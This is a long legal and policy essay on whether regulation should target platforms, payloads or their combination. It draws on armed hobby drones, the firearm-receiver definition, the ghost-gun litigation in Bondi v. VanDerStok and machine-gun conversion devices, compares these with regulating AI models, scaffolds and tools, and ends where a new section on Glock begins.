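# Regulating the Platform or the Payload When Harm Comes From Combining Generic Components

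## Platforms, payloads and control points

Some harms come from combining parts that people make, sell and use for ordinary purposes. Lawmakers who want to prevent such a harm have to choose whether the law should apply to one of the parts, the act of combining them, the use of the result, or the damage afterwards. This choice comes up in firearms law, export control and now the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). A small drone is a simple example.

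A hobby quadcopter is a four-rotor drone with a frame, motors, a battery, a radio link and a flight controller, the small computer that keeps the aircraft level. Most owners attach a camera, but the same aircraft can carry a weapon. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) describes how the armed group Islamic State fitted commercial quadcopters with cheap add-ons and used them to drop small explosives in Iraq and Syria. The group also flew drones to scout and to film propaganda. It bought drones and components from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Other groups have since taken up the practice. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) reports, for example, that the Chin National Army in Myanmar has a dedicated unit that modifies off-the-shelf drones.

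An explosive is dangerous by itself, and the law already controls it. The drone and the add-ons provided a way to deliver it, and none of them looks like a weapon in a shop. OODA Loop's *Low-Cost Drone Add-Ons From China* relays the concern of Ang Cui, who heads the security firm Red Balloon, that a buyer could turn a mainstream quadcopter into a weapon with seemingly unrelated add-ons.

A *platform* is the general-purpose part that other parts attach to, in this case the drone. A *payload* is the part added to a platform that gives the combination its dangerous use. Even a camera might count as a payload if it is flown over a military base, though the same camera is harmless over a wedding. A *generic component* is a part with many ordinary uses, such as a motor or a battery, that can be in either the platform or the payload. A *control point* is the part, person or act to which a legal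 duty attaches. For the armed drone, the candidates include the aircraft's manufacturer, the shop that sells the accessory, the person who joins the two and the pilot.

### Four kinds of rule

Regulators can put an item on a list that carries legal consequences. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that authorises radio equipment, keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. Equipment on the list cannot receive the authorisation that new radio devices need before sale in the United States. In December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones and their "critical components", including motors, batteries and flight controllers (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, 2025). *FCC Adds Drones to the Covered List*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, notes that drones are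 the only device category on the list that explicitly includes components.

The officials behind the decision called drones "inherently dual-use", meaning that they are both commercial products and potential weapons. Yet a drone goes on the list because of where it was made. An official can apply that test without knowing what the drone will carry, but the list also covers many harmless products, and the agency has been making exceptions ever since. By July 21, 2026, the FCC (2026) had exempted toy drones, products that meet a "Buy American" standard, equipment that the Department of War had cleared, and devices with individual approvals. Export-control lists of weapon parts raise the same difficulty, as does the US practice of treating one piece of a gun, the receiver, as the gun.

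Another approach leaves the parts alone and forbids a use. Under Section 363 of a 2018 US aviation law, nobody may fly a drone with a dangerous weapon attached without specific permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) gives the maximum civil penalty as $25,000 per violation. A "dangerous weapon" is anything that someone uses to kill or seriously injure people, or that could easily do so. Because the definition names no products, it covers fireworks and flamethrowers as well as guns, and the drone itself stays legal. Such rules can also apply to suppliers who know what a buyer intends. Export law has a *catch-all control*, which requires a licence for any item, listed or not, when the exporter knows or is told of a forbidden end use or user. Innocent trade continues as before, but enforcement depends on catching the pilot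 or proving what the seller knew.

Lawmakers can also require a *safeguard*, any measure that prevents, blocks or limits a harmful use. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) created a requirement that works somewhat like a licence plate. A drone built to the FAA's standard broadcasts its own position and that of its control station at least once a second, and under section 89.310 of the federal aviation regulations it must not be able to take off unless it is broadcasting. For drones made under an FAA design or production approval, section 89.510 puts the duty on the producer, so the safeguard doesn't depend on the pilot's memory or good intentions. The broadcast helps others find the person flying, as long as nobody disables it, but it doesn't stop anyone from attaching a weapon.

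Finally, the law can make someone pay after harm occurs. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, does this without anyone having to predict which combinations will turn out badly. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators, that tort law also helps prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid causing it. But the victim bears the loss first and must then recover it from a defendant who can be identified, is within a court's reach and has the money. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that preventive rules are worth more when a harm is fast or irreversible. However, such rules require lawmakers to guess the harm in advance, and with a general-purpose technology they will often forbid too much.

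### Four questions about a control point

Whether any of these rules suits a given part depends on how much of the danger the part adds, how easily someone can replace it, how many people the rule would cover, and who can see the parts being combined.

When harm comes from a combination, a part's contribution is better measured by comparing it with its likely replacement than by removing it and seeing how much harm remains. Suppose a drone and its payload together do an amount of harm H, and neither does any harm alone. Removing either one lowers the harm by H, so the two contributions add up to 2H, twice the total harm, and the calculation gives no reason to regulate one rather than the other. Now suppose an attacker without the part could still do harm S with the next best alternative. The part then adds H − S. For an accessory with a hundred near-equivalents, that difference is close to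 zero, even if the accessory looks alarming when fitted.

The danger a part adds depends partly on how easily someone can replace it. Islamic State had at least 16 suppliers, so if one had refused to sell, the others would have remained. Some groups also make their own parts. Paterson and Khalil report that the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham set up its own drone production and 3D-printed components. Advanced computer chips have far fewer alternative suppliers. One company, ASML, supplies all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that leading chip factories use, and another, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of advanced chips, by Curl and Rozenshtein's figures. A rule applied to either company is therefore hard to evade.

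One way to compare rules is to count the people who must obey each one and ask how many of them would otherwise have done harm. A rule on all drones burdens every farmer and wedding photographer who owns one, while a ban on armed flight burdens almost nobody except attackers, who are also the people least likely to obey it. The number of people covered also affects enforcement, because an agency can watch a handful of large manufacturers much more closely than thousands of small assemblers. When an industry is scattered, regulators tend to turn to a more concentrated supplier further up the chain.

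A duty is of little use to someone who lacks the information to carry it out, and knowledge of a combination is usually divided among several parties. A motor factory sees only an order for motors. Rassler traces part of Islamic State's drone programme to two brothers who moved drones and components to the group through companies they had set up in the United Kingdom, Bangladesh and Spain, so a supplier might have seen only another firm placing an order. An online marketplace can see one customer's purchases together, but it also handles an enormous volume of purchases. Only the person who combines the components is certain to see everything, and a malicious assembler is very unlikely to report it. Choosing a control point is difficult largely because the people who know the most about a dangerous combination are often the ones the law is trying to stop.

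### The parts of an AI system

AI systems have parts too, often made by different companies. A *base model* is a general-purpose AI model before anyone adds tools, instructions or an application. By itself, a language model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a web page or send a message. A *tool* is an outside function that an AI system can call, such as a browser, a code runner or an email account. The *scaffold* is all the software around the base model that feeds it information and carries out its actions.

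Together these make an *AI agent*, a system that plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the software around the model into a "harness" that runs this loop and a "scaffold" that supplies tools and extras such as memory. Both are software that somebody adds to a model, so one word can cover them when placing a legal duty.

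An *upstream developer* is the company that trains the base model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A *downstream developer* modifies that model or builds a product on it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts both fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) and adding scaffolding as modifications. A *deployer* is the person or organisation that puts the finished system to use, such as a bank that uses it to answer customers. One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its GPT models and also runs ChatGPT.

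There are few upstream developers and many downstream ones. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from more than 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year, according to Williams and colleagues. An upstream developer knows its model but cannot foresee everything that thousands of others will do with it, and it sees even less once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A downstream developer knows its product but may have only partial knowledge of the model inside it.

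### The model as platform or as payload

A drone is easy to tell from the bomb it carries because the drone has many uses and the bomb has only one. In an AI agent, nearly every part has many uses, including the model and the email account, so what counts as platform or payload depends on which part one holds fixed.

Whether the model or the scaffold around it is the platform depends on which one is held fixed. If the model is fixed, it is the platform, and the tools connected to it are the payload that gives it a dangerous use. A model that only returns text can draft a fraudulent email, but someone still has to send it. If it is connected to an email account and a list of addresses, the system can send thousands. If the scaffold is fixed instead, it is the platform and the model is the payload. A loop that passes text back and forth, a browser and a code runner are ordinary software, and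 with a weak model they may accomplish very little. With a model that is very good at finding security flaws, the same software might break into a company's network.

Both descriptions can be true of the same agent. They lead to different rules:

| Kind of rule | If the model is the platform | If the model is the payload |
|---|---|---|
| Listing an item | List particular tools, such as software made for break-ins | List models above some level of capability |
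| Forbidding a use or a knowing supply | Forbid connecting an agent to certain tools, or using it for fraud | Forbid supplying the model to certain users or countries |
| Requiring safeguards | Require human approval before the agent takes risky actions | Require testing before release, and training the model to refuse |
| Making someone pay after harm | Hold the downstream developer or the deployer liable | Hold the upstream developer liable |

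People who favour regulating how AI models are used, rather than the models themselves, can cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose phrase "AI safety is not a model property" Curl and Rozenshtein quote. The argument is that whether an output does harm depends on its context, and a model has no reliable access to that context. One argument for regulating the models is that upstream developers control the capabilities on which every later product relies, so a flaw fixed there need not be fixed again thousands of times. Regulators who sort models by capability also take this approach, using capability as a proxy for risk. Williams and colleagues think that is sensible, but they add that a less advanced model could in theory become unacceptably risky after enough downstream improvement.

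The better description probably varies with the harm. Sexual images of children are harmful whoever makes them and for whatever reason, so restricting the model's ability to make them loses nothing of value. A fraudulent email and an honest advertisement can share most of their words, and the deployer or the user is much better placed to know which one is being sent. Detailed knowledge of viruses is a harder case. It can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon, which is a reason to regulate close to the user, where the purpose is easier to see. But the damage from a weapon would be irreversible, which is a reason to act earlier, at the model, before anyone's purpose is known.

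## The firearm receiver as the legal stand-in for the gun

Most parts of a gun can be bought separately and replaced, so gun laws have to specify which part counts as the gun when it is disassembled. Under US federal law, that part is the *receiver*, which houses the firing parts and which the other parts attach to. On a handgun, it is usually called the *frame*.

Congress made the receiver the legal stand-in for the gun in the Gun Control Act of 1968, which it passed shortly after the assassinations of Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. Criminals had been getting around state rules on in-person sales by ordering guns through the mail. Under the Act, anyone in the business of making, importing or selling firearms needs a federal licence and must keep records of sales. Makers and importers must also put a serial number on every gun. Congress added background checks on buyers in 1993.

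These duties apply to a "firearm", which the Act defines as a weapon that fires a projectile by means of an explosive, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The definition also covers the frame or receiver of any such weapon, silencers, and destructive devices such as grenades. A bare receiver is therefore legally a gun, and a customer who buys one from a dealer goes through a background check even though it can't fire. The same customer can buy a barrel without a check. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, conceded in the litigation that led to the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) that the Act's definition of a weapon gives it no power over "standalone triggers, barrels, stocks, or magazines".

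From 1938 to 1968, the federal definition of a firearm included "any part or parts" of one, which on its face meant every spring and screw. The 1968 Act kept that breadth for silencers and a few other items but otherwise limited the definition to the frame or receiver. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, presumed that Congress had singled out the receiver because of its special role in building a gun. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, gave a mechanical reason. A gun needs something to set off the cartridge and something to seal the chamber while the cartridge fires, and the receiver brings the two together.

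The advantages of regulating the receiver are mostly administrative. The receiver is no more dangerous than the barrel, since a gun needs both. But an ordinary gun has only one receiver, which lasts as long as the gun does, and in 1968 it nearly always came from a factory. A rule on receivers therefore applies about once per gun, while a rule on every part would also apply each time someone replaced a worn spring.

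Police depend on the receiver's serial number when they trace a gun. The number leads them to the maker, whose records lead to a dealer, whose records lead to the first buyer. Parsons (2026), in *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, an article for a site run by the gun-control group Everytown, explains that dealers keep their own sales records and hand them to ATF only when they go out of business. ATF then makes those records searchable by serial number but not by name, because federal law forbids a registry of gun owners. An investigator who recovers a gun without a serial number therefore has almost no way to begin a trace.

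Regulating the receiver as if it were the gun works as long as people can tell which part is the receiver and the law covers the firms that make receivers. There have been problems with both conditions.

### The rifle that did not fit the definition

The Act doesn't define "frame" or "receiver". In 1968 the agency that later became ATF defined a receiver by its contents, as the part that "provides housing for the hammer, bolt or breechblock, and firing mechanism" and that is "usually threaded at its forward portion to receive the barrel". The hammer delivers the blow that sets off the cartridge, and the bolt or breechblock closes the rear of the barrel.

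The AR-15, one of the most popular rifles in the United States, is semi-automatic, meaning it fires a single shot for each pull of the trigger. Its housing has two halves, the upper and lower receivers, and the parts listed in the old definition are split between them.

| Item in the old definition | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Yes | No |
| Bolt or breechblock | No | Yes |
| Firing mechanism | The trigger and the parts it works | The firing pin, inside the bolt |
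| Threading for the barrel | No | Yes |

ATF had long treated the lower half as the receiver. Manufacturers put the serial number there and dealers ran background checks on it, so people in the trade had little reason to compare the part with the regulation. Criminal defendants had a reason, because the regulation joined the parts that a receiver houses with "and", and the lower half did not house the bolt.

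In *United States v. Jimenez* (2016), federal prosecutors in Northern California charged Alejandro Jimenez, who had a felony conviction, over an AR-15 lower receiver. Judge James Donato dismissed the case, holding that the part didn't match the definition of a receiver and that the definition gave an ordinary person no fair warning that the law covered it. In *United States v. Roh*, prosecutors accused Joseph Roh of making AR-15 receivers without a licence in Southern California. In a 2019 tentative ruling, Judge James Selna found that the lower half was not a receiver under the regulation. Before he made the ruling final, the government struck a deal that let Roh plead guilty and later withdraw the plea if he stayed out of trouble, so the ruling never took effect. Later that year, in *United States v. Rowold*, Judge James Carr in Ohio dismissed charges based on AR-15 lower receivers because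 he could not reconcile ATF's classification with the words of its own regulation.

These trial-court rulings bound no other court, and manufacturers kept marking the lower half. If other courts had adopted the reasoning, however, the AR-15 would have had no receiver under the law. The assembled rifle would still have been a firearm, but a seller could have shipped the two halves separately, with no serial number on either and no check on the buyer. Many modern pistols also fit the legal definition of a receiver poorly, because they use a spring-loaded striker instead of a hammer.

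ATF fixed the definition in 2022 by making it depend on one component instead of several. For a rifle, the receiver is now the part that houses the bolt, or whatever else seals the breech. For a handgun, the frame is the part that houses the sear, the catch that holds back the hammer or striker until the shooter pulls the trigger. Under the rifle test alone, the receiver of an AR-15 would be the upper half, which houses the bolt, but manufacturers had been putting the serial number on the lower half. ATF therefore kept most of its earlier classifications in force, including the one that makes the lower half the receiver. The rule names the AR-15, the most prominent rifle in the dispute, as an exception to the general test.

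### Unfinished receivers and parts kits

A second weakness was that the Act doesn't define the point during manufacture at which a lump of metal or plastic becomes a receiver. For years ATF decided this case by case. A manufacturer could send in a sample, and the agency judged how complete it was by comparing it with a finished part of the same type.

Companies learned to sell unfinished receivers that ATF did not then consider far enough along to be receivers. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF "Ghost Gun" Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) lists some of the trade names for these products, including "blanks", "castings" and "80%" receivers. Companies sold them as parts, either alone or in kits with the remaining parts of a pistol and some tools. Neither kind of sale involved a background check, a sales record or a serial number.

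Most of the Act also didn't apply to what the buyer did next. It requires licensed businesses to put serial numbers on guns, but not people who make guns for private use. That exemption did little harm in 1968, when the equipment and materials were, in ATF's words, "far too expensive" for most individuals to make guns reliably. Reinforced plastics and 3D printing changed that. A kit moves the last stage of manufacture from a factory, where the law applies, to a home, where it mostly doesn't. Hobbyists enjoy the assembly, but the kits also suit people who could not pass a background check or who want a gun that police cannot trace. Police and journalists call the results *ghost guns*. ATF calls them privately made firearms, a somewhat wider term that also includes guns people print or machine at home from scratch.

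### The 2022 rule and the word "readily"

In April 2022 ATF issued a rule to bring these products under the Act. The rule extended the definition of a firearm to any kit of weapon parts designed to become a working gun, or that a buyer could readily turn into one. It extended "frame or receiver" to include a partly complete, disassembled or nonfunctional one that a person could readily finish. Sellers of covered products had to get licences, run background checks, keep records and add serial numbers, as gun makers already did. ATF also withdrew its earlier letters telling companies that particular unfinished frames and kits were not firearms.

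Much depends on "readily". Under the rule it means a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", though it need not be the quickest or easiest one available. ATF weighs eight factors:

- how long the work takes
- how easy it is
- what expertise it requires
- what equipment it requires
- whether the other necessary parts come with the item or are easy to get
- what it costs
- how much of the item the work has to change
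- whether the work is feasible at all, or would damage the item

The factors have no fixed weights, and ATF may consider others. Raw material, such as an unformed block of metal, liquid plastic or a rough casting, doesn't count as a receiver until it is "clearly identifiable" as an unfinished part of a weapon.

ATF also gave itself permission to consider any templates, instructions, tools or marketing materials that the seller supplies. Thomas's dissent reproduces two pictures from an ATF letter to dealers, both showing unfinished AR-15 receivers at the same early stage. ATF treats the one that comes with tools and a *jig*, a guide for the work, as a firearm, but not the bare one. The legal duty therefore depends on what the seller supplies with the receiver.

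This rule regulates a combination of items, and its appeal is that a seller who supplies everything needed to finish a gun has a fair idea of what the customer will do with it. But it covers only items that are combined at the point of sale or by the seller's arrangement. A customer who buys the blank from one company and the tools from another may end up with the same items, and neither seller need know about the other. The rule partly addresses this by letting ATF count items that the seller makes available in some other way, but it can't do much about two unrelated firms.

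The rule made licensed dealers and gunsmiths, not private makers, responsible for marking homemade guns. A licensee who takes in an unmarked one has to mark it within seven days, or before passing it on if that comes sooner. The rule also required licensees to keep their records indefinitely, instead of for 20 years.

### *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Gun makers, hobbyists and others sued before ATF could start enforcing the rule. A federal district court in Texas threw out the rule in 2023, and the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit largely agreed. The appeals court held that the Act did not cover parts kits or unfinished receivers, however close to complete they were. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7 to 2 on March 26, 2025.

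The form of the lawsuit did a lot to settle the outcome. The plaintiffs brought a *facial* challenge, which attacks the rule itself without regard to any particular product. The Court treated it as undisputed that they had to show the rule was inconsistent with the Act on its face. Because they argued that the Act covers no kits and no unfinished receivers at all, the government could defeat their claim by identifying one kit and one unfinished receiver that the Act does cover.

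The Supreme Court's example was Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained every part of a Glock-style pistol. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit turned it into a working gun in 21 minutes with common tools. Justice Gorsuch asked first whether the kit was a "weapon" as sold, and then whether a buyer could readily convert it to fire.

On the first question he relied partly on everyday speech. "Weapon" is an *artifact noun*, a word for a thing that people make for a purpose, and speakers often use such words for unfinished things when the purpose is plain. A novelist may ask a friend to read her novel when it is still a manuscript, and someone who buys a flat-packed table from IKEA will say he bought a table. A rifle taken apart for cleaning is still a weapon. The statute's text also supported this reading. It lists starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events,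 as weapons, although a person has to alter one before it can fire a bullet. It also covers weapons that someone may "readily" convert, which implies that some weapons don't yet work.

Gorsuch also used the starter gun to answer the second question. An appeals court had found in 2006 that a person without special knowledge could convert one in less than an hour. If that counts as ready conversion, so does 21 minutes of similar work. The Act itself thus gave Gorsuch a rough benchmark for "readily", so he did not need to decide whether ATF's eight factors were sound.

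Gorsuch treated unfinished frames in much the same way, using a partly complete Polymer80 frame as the example. "Frame" and "receiver" are artifact nouns too. Elsewhere the Act requires a serial number on the "receiver or frame" of every firearm, including silencers, which have no frame in the ordinary sense, so Congress must have used the words flexibly. ATF had for decades treated some unfinished frames as firearms. The plaintiffs' lawyer had told the justices that he did not dispute that earlier practice, which Gorsuch said "all but gives the game away".

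Gorsuch thought the plaintiffs' best argument came from neighbouring provisions, where Congress expressly covered collections of parts for silencers and destructive devices. The plaintiffs concluded that the definition of a weapon, which has no such words, covers no kits. Gorsuch agreed that this definition is narrower than those provisions, but he thought that did not establish how narrow it is. It could exclude loose triggers and barrels and still cover a kit containing all the parts of a pistol.

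The Court left open much of what matters to a manufacturer. Gorsuch compared the problem to a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time until it is no longer a heap. Some kits will be too incomplete, or too hard to finish, to be weapons, but the Court declined to say which. It also didn't decide how unfinished a frame can be and still count as one, or how much weight ATF may give to jigs and instructions. It didn't consider the new definitions that closed the AR-15 gap, because the plaintiffs had not challenged them. It assumed, for this case only, that the demanding test for facial challenges applied, because neither side had properly argued the point.

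In his dissent, Thomas argued that an object somebody must convert into a receiver isn't a receiver yet, because to convert an object is to change it into something else. He stressed that Congress put "readily be converted" in the clause about weapons and left it out of the clause about receivers. ATF had made the same point in a court filing in January 2021, little more than a year before it issued the rule. Thomas also objected to the idea that marketing materials could turn a piece of metal into a gun. He argued that the kits weren't weapons either, because a "weapon" under the Act must have a working frame or receiver and the kits didn't contain one.

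Thomas also relied on a 1992 decision, *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms*. The company sold a pistol with a conversion kit that let the buyer make a short-barrelled rifle, which federal law taxes and requires to be registered. The question was whether the company had "made" such a rifle by selling the pieces. The justices found the statute unclear and, because violating it could be a crime, applied the *rule of lenity* and read it in the company's favour. Thomas would have done the same here. The majority found the statute unambiguous, at least as applied to the Polymer80 products.

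The argument that the frame clause omits any mention of ready conversion seems stronger for frames than for kits. A complete kit can come within the clause that does mention it, while a loose frame depends on the words "frame or receiver" alone. The majority's answer works for a frame that is minutes from completion, but it gives ATF much less support for regulating a product that needs many hours of skilled work.

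Thomas raised a consequence that would have affected millions of AR-15 owners. A separate statute bans possession of most machine guns and counts a machine gun's receiver as a machine gun. Owners can convert an AR-15 to automatic fire with a small conversion device. Thomas asked why an ordinary AR-15 isn't already an unfinished machine gun if an unfinished receiver is already a receiver. The majority replied that the two statutes use different language and address different problems, and noted that the government had said AR-15 receivers do not qualify. That reply considerably reassures owners, though it relies partly on the government's assurance.

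Justice Samuel Alito dissented separately on narrower grounds. He agreed that the rule was lawful as applied to the two Polymer80 products, which he called "extreme situations". But he objected that the Court had used a test that almost no challenger to a regulation could pass, when the parties had barely discussed it. He would have asked for more argument or sent the case back.

Two of the justices in the majority disagreed about how much uncertainty the decision left. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the line between covered and uncovered kits "is not entirely clear", and that a seller acting in good faith might struggle to find it. He saw a safeguard in the Act's rules on licensing, record-keeping and serial numbers, which punish only *wilful* violations, meaning those by people who know their conduct is unlawful. Background-check offences require only that a person knew the facts, so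 for those he relied on the government's statement that it would probably not charge someone who was unaware of breaking the law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the worry unfounded because a company in doubt can send its product to ATF and ask whether it is covered.

### Counting guns without serial numbers

ATF was persuaded to act by a rise in the number of ghost guns that police submitted for tracing. Law-enforcement agencies sent the federal government about 1,600 in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. ATF reports that from 2016 to 2021 police found about 45,240 suspected homemade guns at potential crime scenes, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026).

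Changes in reporting probably account for some of the rise, but a rise that steep is hard to attribute to reporting alone. Each count depends on an officer recognising a homemade gun and on a department choosing to submit it, and both became more likely as ghost guns got into the news. The words "suspected" and "potential" also limit the counts, since a gun that police pick up at a scene may have played no part in a crime. The total mixes guns from kits with other homemade guns, so it can't show how many began as a product that the 2022 rule would have covered. Both counts stop in 2021, before the rule existed, so they can't show whether it worked.

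Recoveries also don't measure how much harm the kits added. Some of the people who carried these guns could have bought or stolen an ordinary one, and for them the kit changed little except whether the gun could be traced. But the government told the Supreme Court that attempts to trace ghost guns to an owner had proved "almost entirely futile". The evidence is therefore stronger on tracing than on the Act's other purpose, keeping guns from people who are legally barred from having them.

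### The rule at the end of 2026

The 2025 decision settled whether Congress had given ATF the power to regulate some kits, but not whether the Constitution allows the rule. The case went back to Texas, where it continued as *Defense Distributed v. Blanche*. Defense Distributed sells gun-making products, and its co-plaintiff, the Second Amendment Foundation, is a gun-rights group. In a press release, *SAF FILES MOTION IN CASE CHALLENGING ATF’S FRAME AND RECEIVER RULE* (2026), the foundation argued that the rule covers "precursor" parts that are not firearms in their current state and become functional only after further manufacturing.

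In August 2026 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled for the rule's challengers. He found the definitions too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, because they don't establish when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm. According to TechSpot, he thought the eight factors left people guessing and gave ATF too much discretion. Kavanaugh had raised the same worry but didn't take it nearly as far. O'Connor also held that the rule violates the Second Amendment right to bear arms, under which the government must show that a modern restriction fits the country's historical tradition. The government had cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor answered that those laws dealt with accidental explosions and defective products, whereas this rule is about tracing guns and screening buyers. He added that private gun-making was common in early America.

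The order is narrow. According to Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional*, a post on a gun-trade blog, it protects only Defense Distributed and the foundation's current and future members, and only for four of the company's products. One is a kit and the others are unfinished frames, an unfinished receiver and a grip module. Everyone else remains subject to the rule, though a buyer can presumably gain the order's protection by joining the foundation. State laws on unserialised guns are unaffected. In late August the administration was weighing an appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust in* (2026).

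ATF itself had not moved to repeal the definitions. In the spring it published 34 final and proposed rule changes, which it described in a press release as relief for law-abiding gun owners and businesses (ATF, 2026). In the frames and receivers section of its web page about the changes, ATF says it is still reviewing "more technically challenging" rules and will publish a proposal if it finds that changes are needed.

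A precise replacement definition may miss some guns or be easy to design around, while a flexible one may be too vague to enforce. The old list of parts was precise, but it missed the AR-15. With a fixed percentage of completion, every manufacturer would know exactly where to stop. The eight factors are harder to design around, but O'Connor found them too loose to enforce. Congress could write a sharper definition, and the Congressional Research Service points out that it is free to confirm, alter or reverse the 2025 decision. Export officials face a similar problem with parts of weapons systems, and they use a test of whether a part is "specially designed".

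One of the spring proposals would limit how long the records used to trace serial numbers are kept. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*, says that ATF wants to replace the indefinite record-keeping of the 2022 rule with a fixed period and is choosing between 20 and 30 years. A similar limit would apply to the records that ATF holds from dealers that have closed. Parsons estimates that the proposal would hinder roughly 50,000 traces a year. That is a campaign group's estimate of a rule that ATF has only proposed, but it is more than twice the number of ghost guns that police sent for tracing in 2021. These guns would all have a serial number on the receiver, but the records for the older ones might no longer exist.

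## Machine-gun conversion devices and the pistols that accept them

A *conversion device* is a small part that makes a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, so that it keeps shooting as long as someone holds the trigger. The best-known kind is the "Glock switch", named after the Austrian company whose pistols it most often fits, though Glock does not sell it. According to Giffords' *State of Minnesota v. Glock, Inc., & Glock Ges.m.b.H*, a case page from a gun-control group that is helping Minnesota sue the company, a switch is no bigger than a LEGO brick and can cost as little as $10.

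Federal law regulates the payload by banning the conversion device, or switch. Switches still circulate despite the ban, and since 2024 cities and states have also tried to impose duties on the companies that make and sell the pistols.

### A loose part that counts as a machine gun

The National Firearms Act of 1934 defines a machine gun as a weapon that automatically fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". The definition, in section 5845(b) of the tax code, also covers "any part designed and intended solely and exclusively" for turning a weapon into a machine gun. A switch is therefore legally a machine gun even if its owner has no pistol. Since 1986 federal law has barred private citizens from possessing newly made machine guns, and offenders face up to ten years in prison.

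The words "solely and exclusively" keep ordinary springs and screws out of the definition. A switch has no lawful use for a private owner, so the ban places almost no burden on law-abiding gun owners, and a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the owner planned to shoot anyone. Few of the drone accessories that Islamic State bought would fit such a rule, because they had other uses. The definition also includes a "combination of parts" designed and intended for conversion, so a set of pieces can count even if no single piece would.

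The definition, however, depends on how the trigger works, not on how fast the gun fires. A *bump stock* is a replacement shoulder stock that uses a rifle's recoil to help the shooter fire again very quickly. For years ATF told makers that such devices were not machine guns. It reversed itself and told owners to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in after a gunman used them to kill dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017. Michael Cargill, a Texas gun-shop owner, handed his in and sued. Welty recounts in *Supreme Court: Bump Stocks Are Legal* that Cargill lost at trial and on his first appeal, then won when the full appeals court reheard the case.

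In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that a bump stock does not make a rifle a machine gun. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that a shooter has to release and reset the trigger between shots, with or without a bump stock, so each shot takes a separate function of the trigger. He added that the firing isn't automatic, because the shooter has to keep working the rifle by hand. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, read "single function of the trigger" from the shooter's perspective, so that one pull that starts a continuous burst is a single function. Justice Alito joined the majority but noted that Congress could amend the statute.

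Lower courts have split over another attachment, the *forced reset trigger*, a replacement trigger that also allows very rapid fire. The Delaware Department of Justice's *Attorney General Kathy Jennings Sues Trump Administration* (2025) reports that a federal judge in New York held that these triggers are machine guns and one in Texas held that they aren't. Delaware and other states sued in 2025 to stop the federal government from distributing the triggers within their borders. They dropped the case in April 2026 under an agreement that keeps the triggers out of 17 states, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings, coalition keep machine gun devices out of Delaware* (2026).

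### Why a ban on the part is hard to enforce

The Glock switch, by contrast, is illegal on any reading of the law, but it has still spread. ATF reported that recoveries of switches and other conversion devices rose 570 percent between 2012–2016 and 2017–2021, from 814 to 5,454. By late 2025 the agency was reporting more than 30,000 over five years, though it may not have counted them in the same way. Chicago's mayor says that police there have recovered more than 1,300 switches tied to violent crimes, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Glock must face Chicago's lawsuit over machine gun conversion, judge rules* (2025). In November 2026 the sheriff's office in Hennepin County, Minnesota, announced the seizure of nearly 1,000, more than the 814 devices ATF recorded nationwide from 2012 to 2016 (O'Neal (2026), in *1,000 ‘Glock switch’ machine gun conversion devices seized in Hennepin Co*).

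Some of the increase must come from better recognition, as with ghost guns, and Minneapolis police began tracking switches only in 2021. But Giffords reports that incidents of machine-gun fire in Minneapolis rose sharply from 2020 to 2022 while shootings overall declined. A burst of automatic fire is much easier to notice than a small piece of plastic or metal, so this is better evidence of a real rise, even though it comes from a party to a lawsuit.

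Possession bans can be enforced only when someone finds the device. A pistol fitted with a switch has a serial number on its receiver and usually began with a sale by a licensed dealer, but the switch has no licensed maker, serial number or sales record. The gun industry's trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, told Maryland legislators that criminals overwhelmingly smuggle the devices in or make them illegally, often on 3D printers (NSSF). Police therefore have no small group of suppliers to watch. Seizures do little to reduce the supply because replacements are cheap. The Week's *Precedent-setting lawsuit against Glock seeks gun industry accountability* quotes Matthew Platkin, then New Jersey's attorney general, as saying a switch costs less than $20. At that price, replacing the Hennepin County haul would cost less than $20,000.

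Platkin also said that people who make switches often print Glock logos on them, which leads some buyers to think the devices are legitimate. A ten-year sentence can't deter a buyer who doesn't know the part is illegal.

### Whether Glock should have changed the pistol

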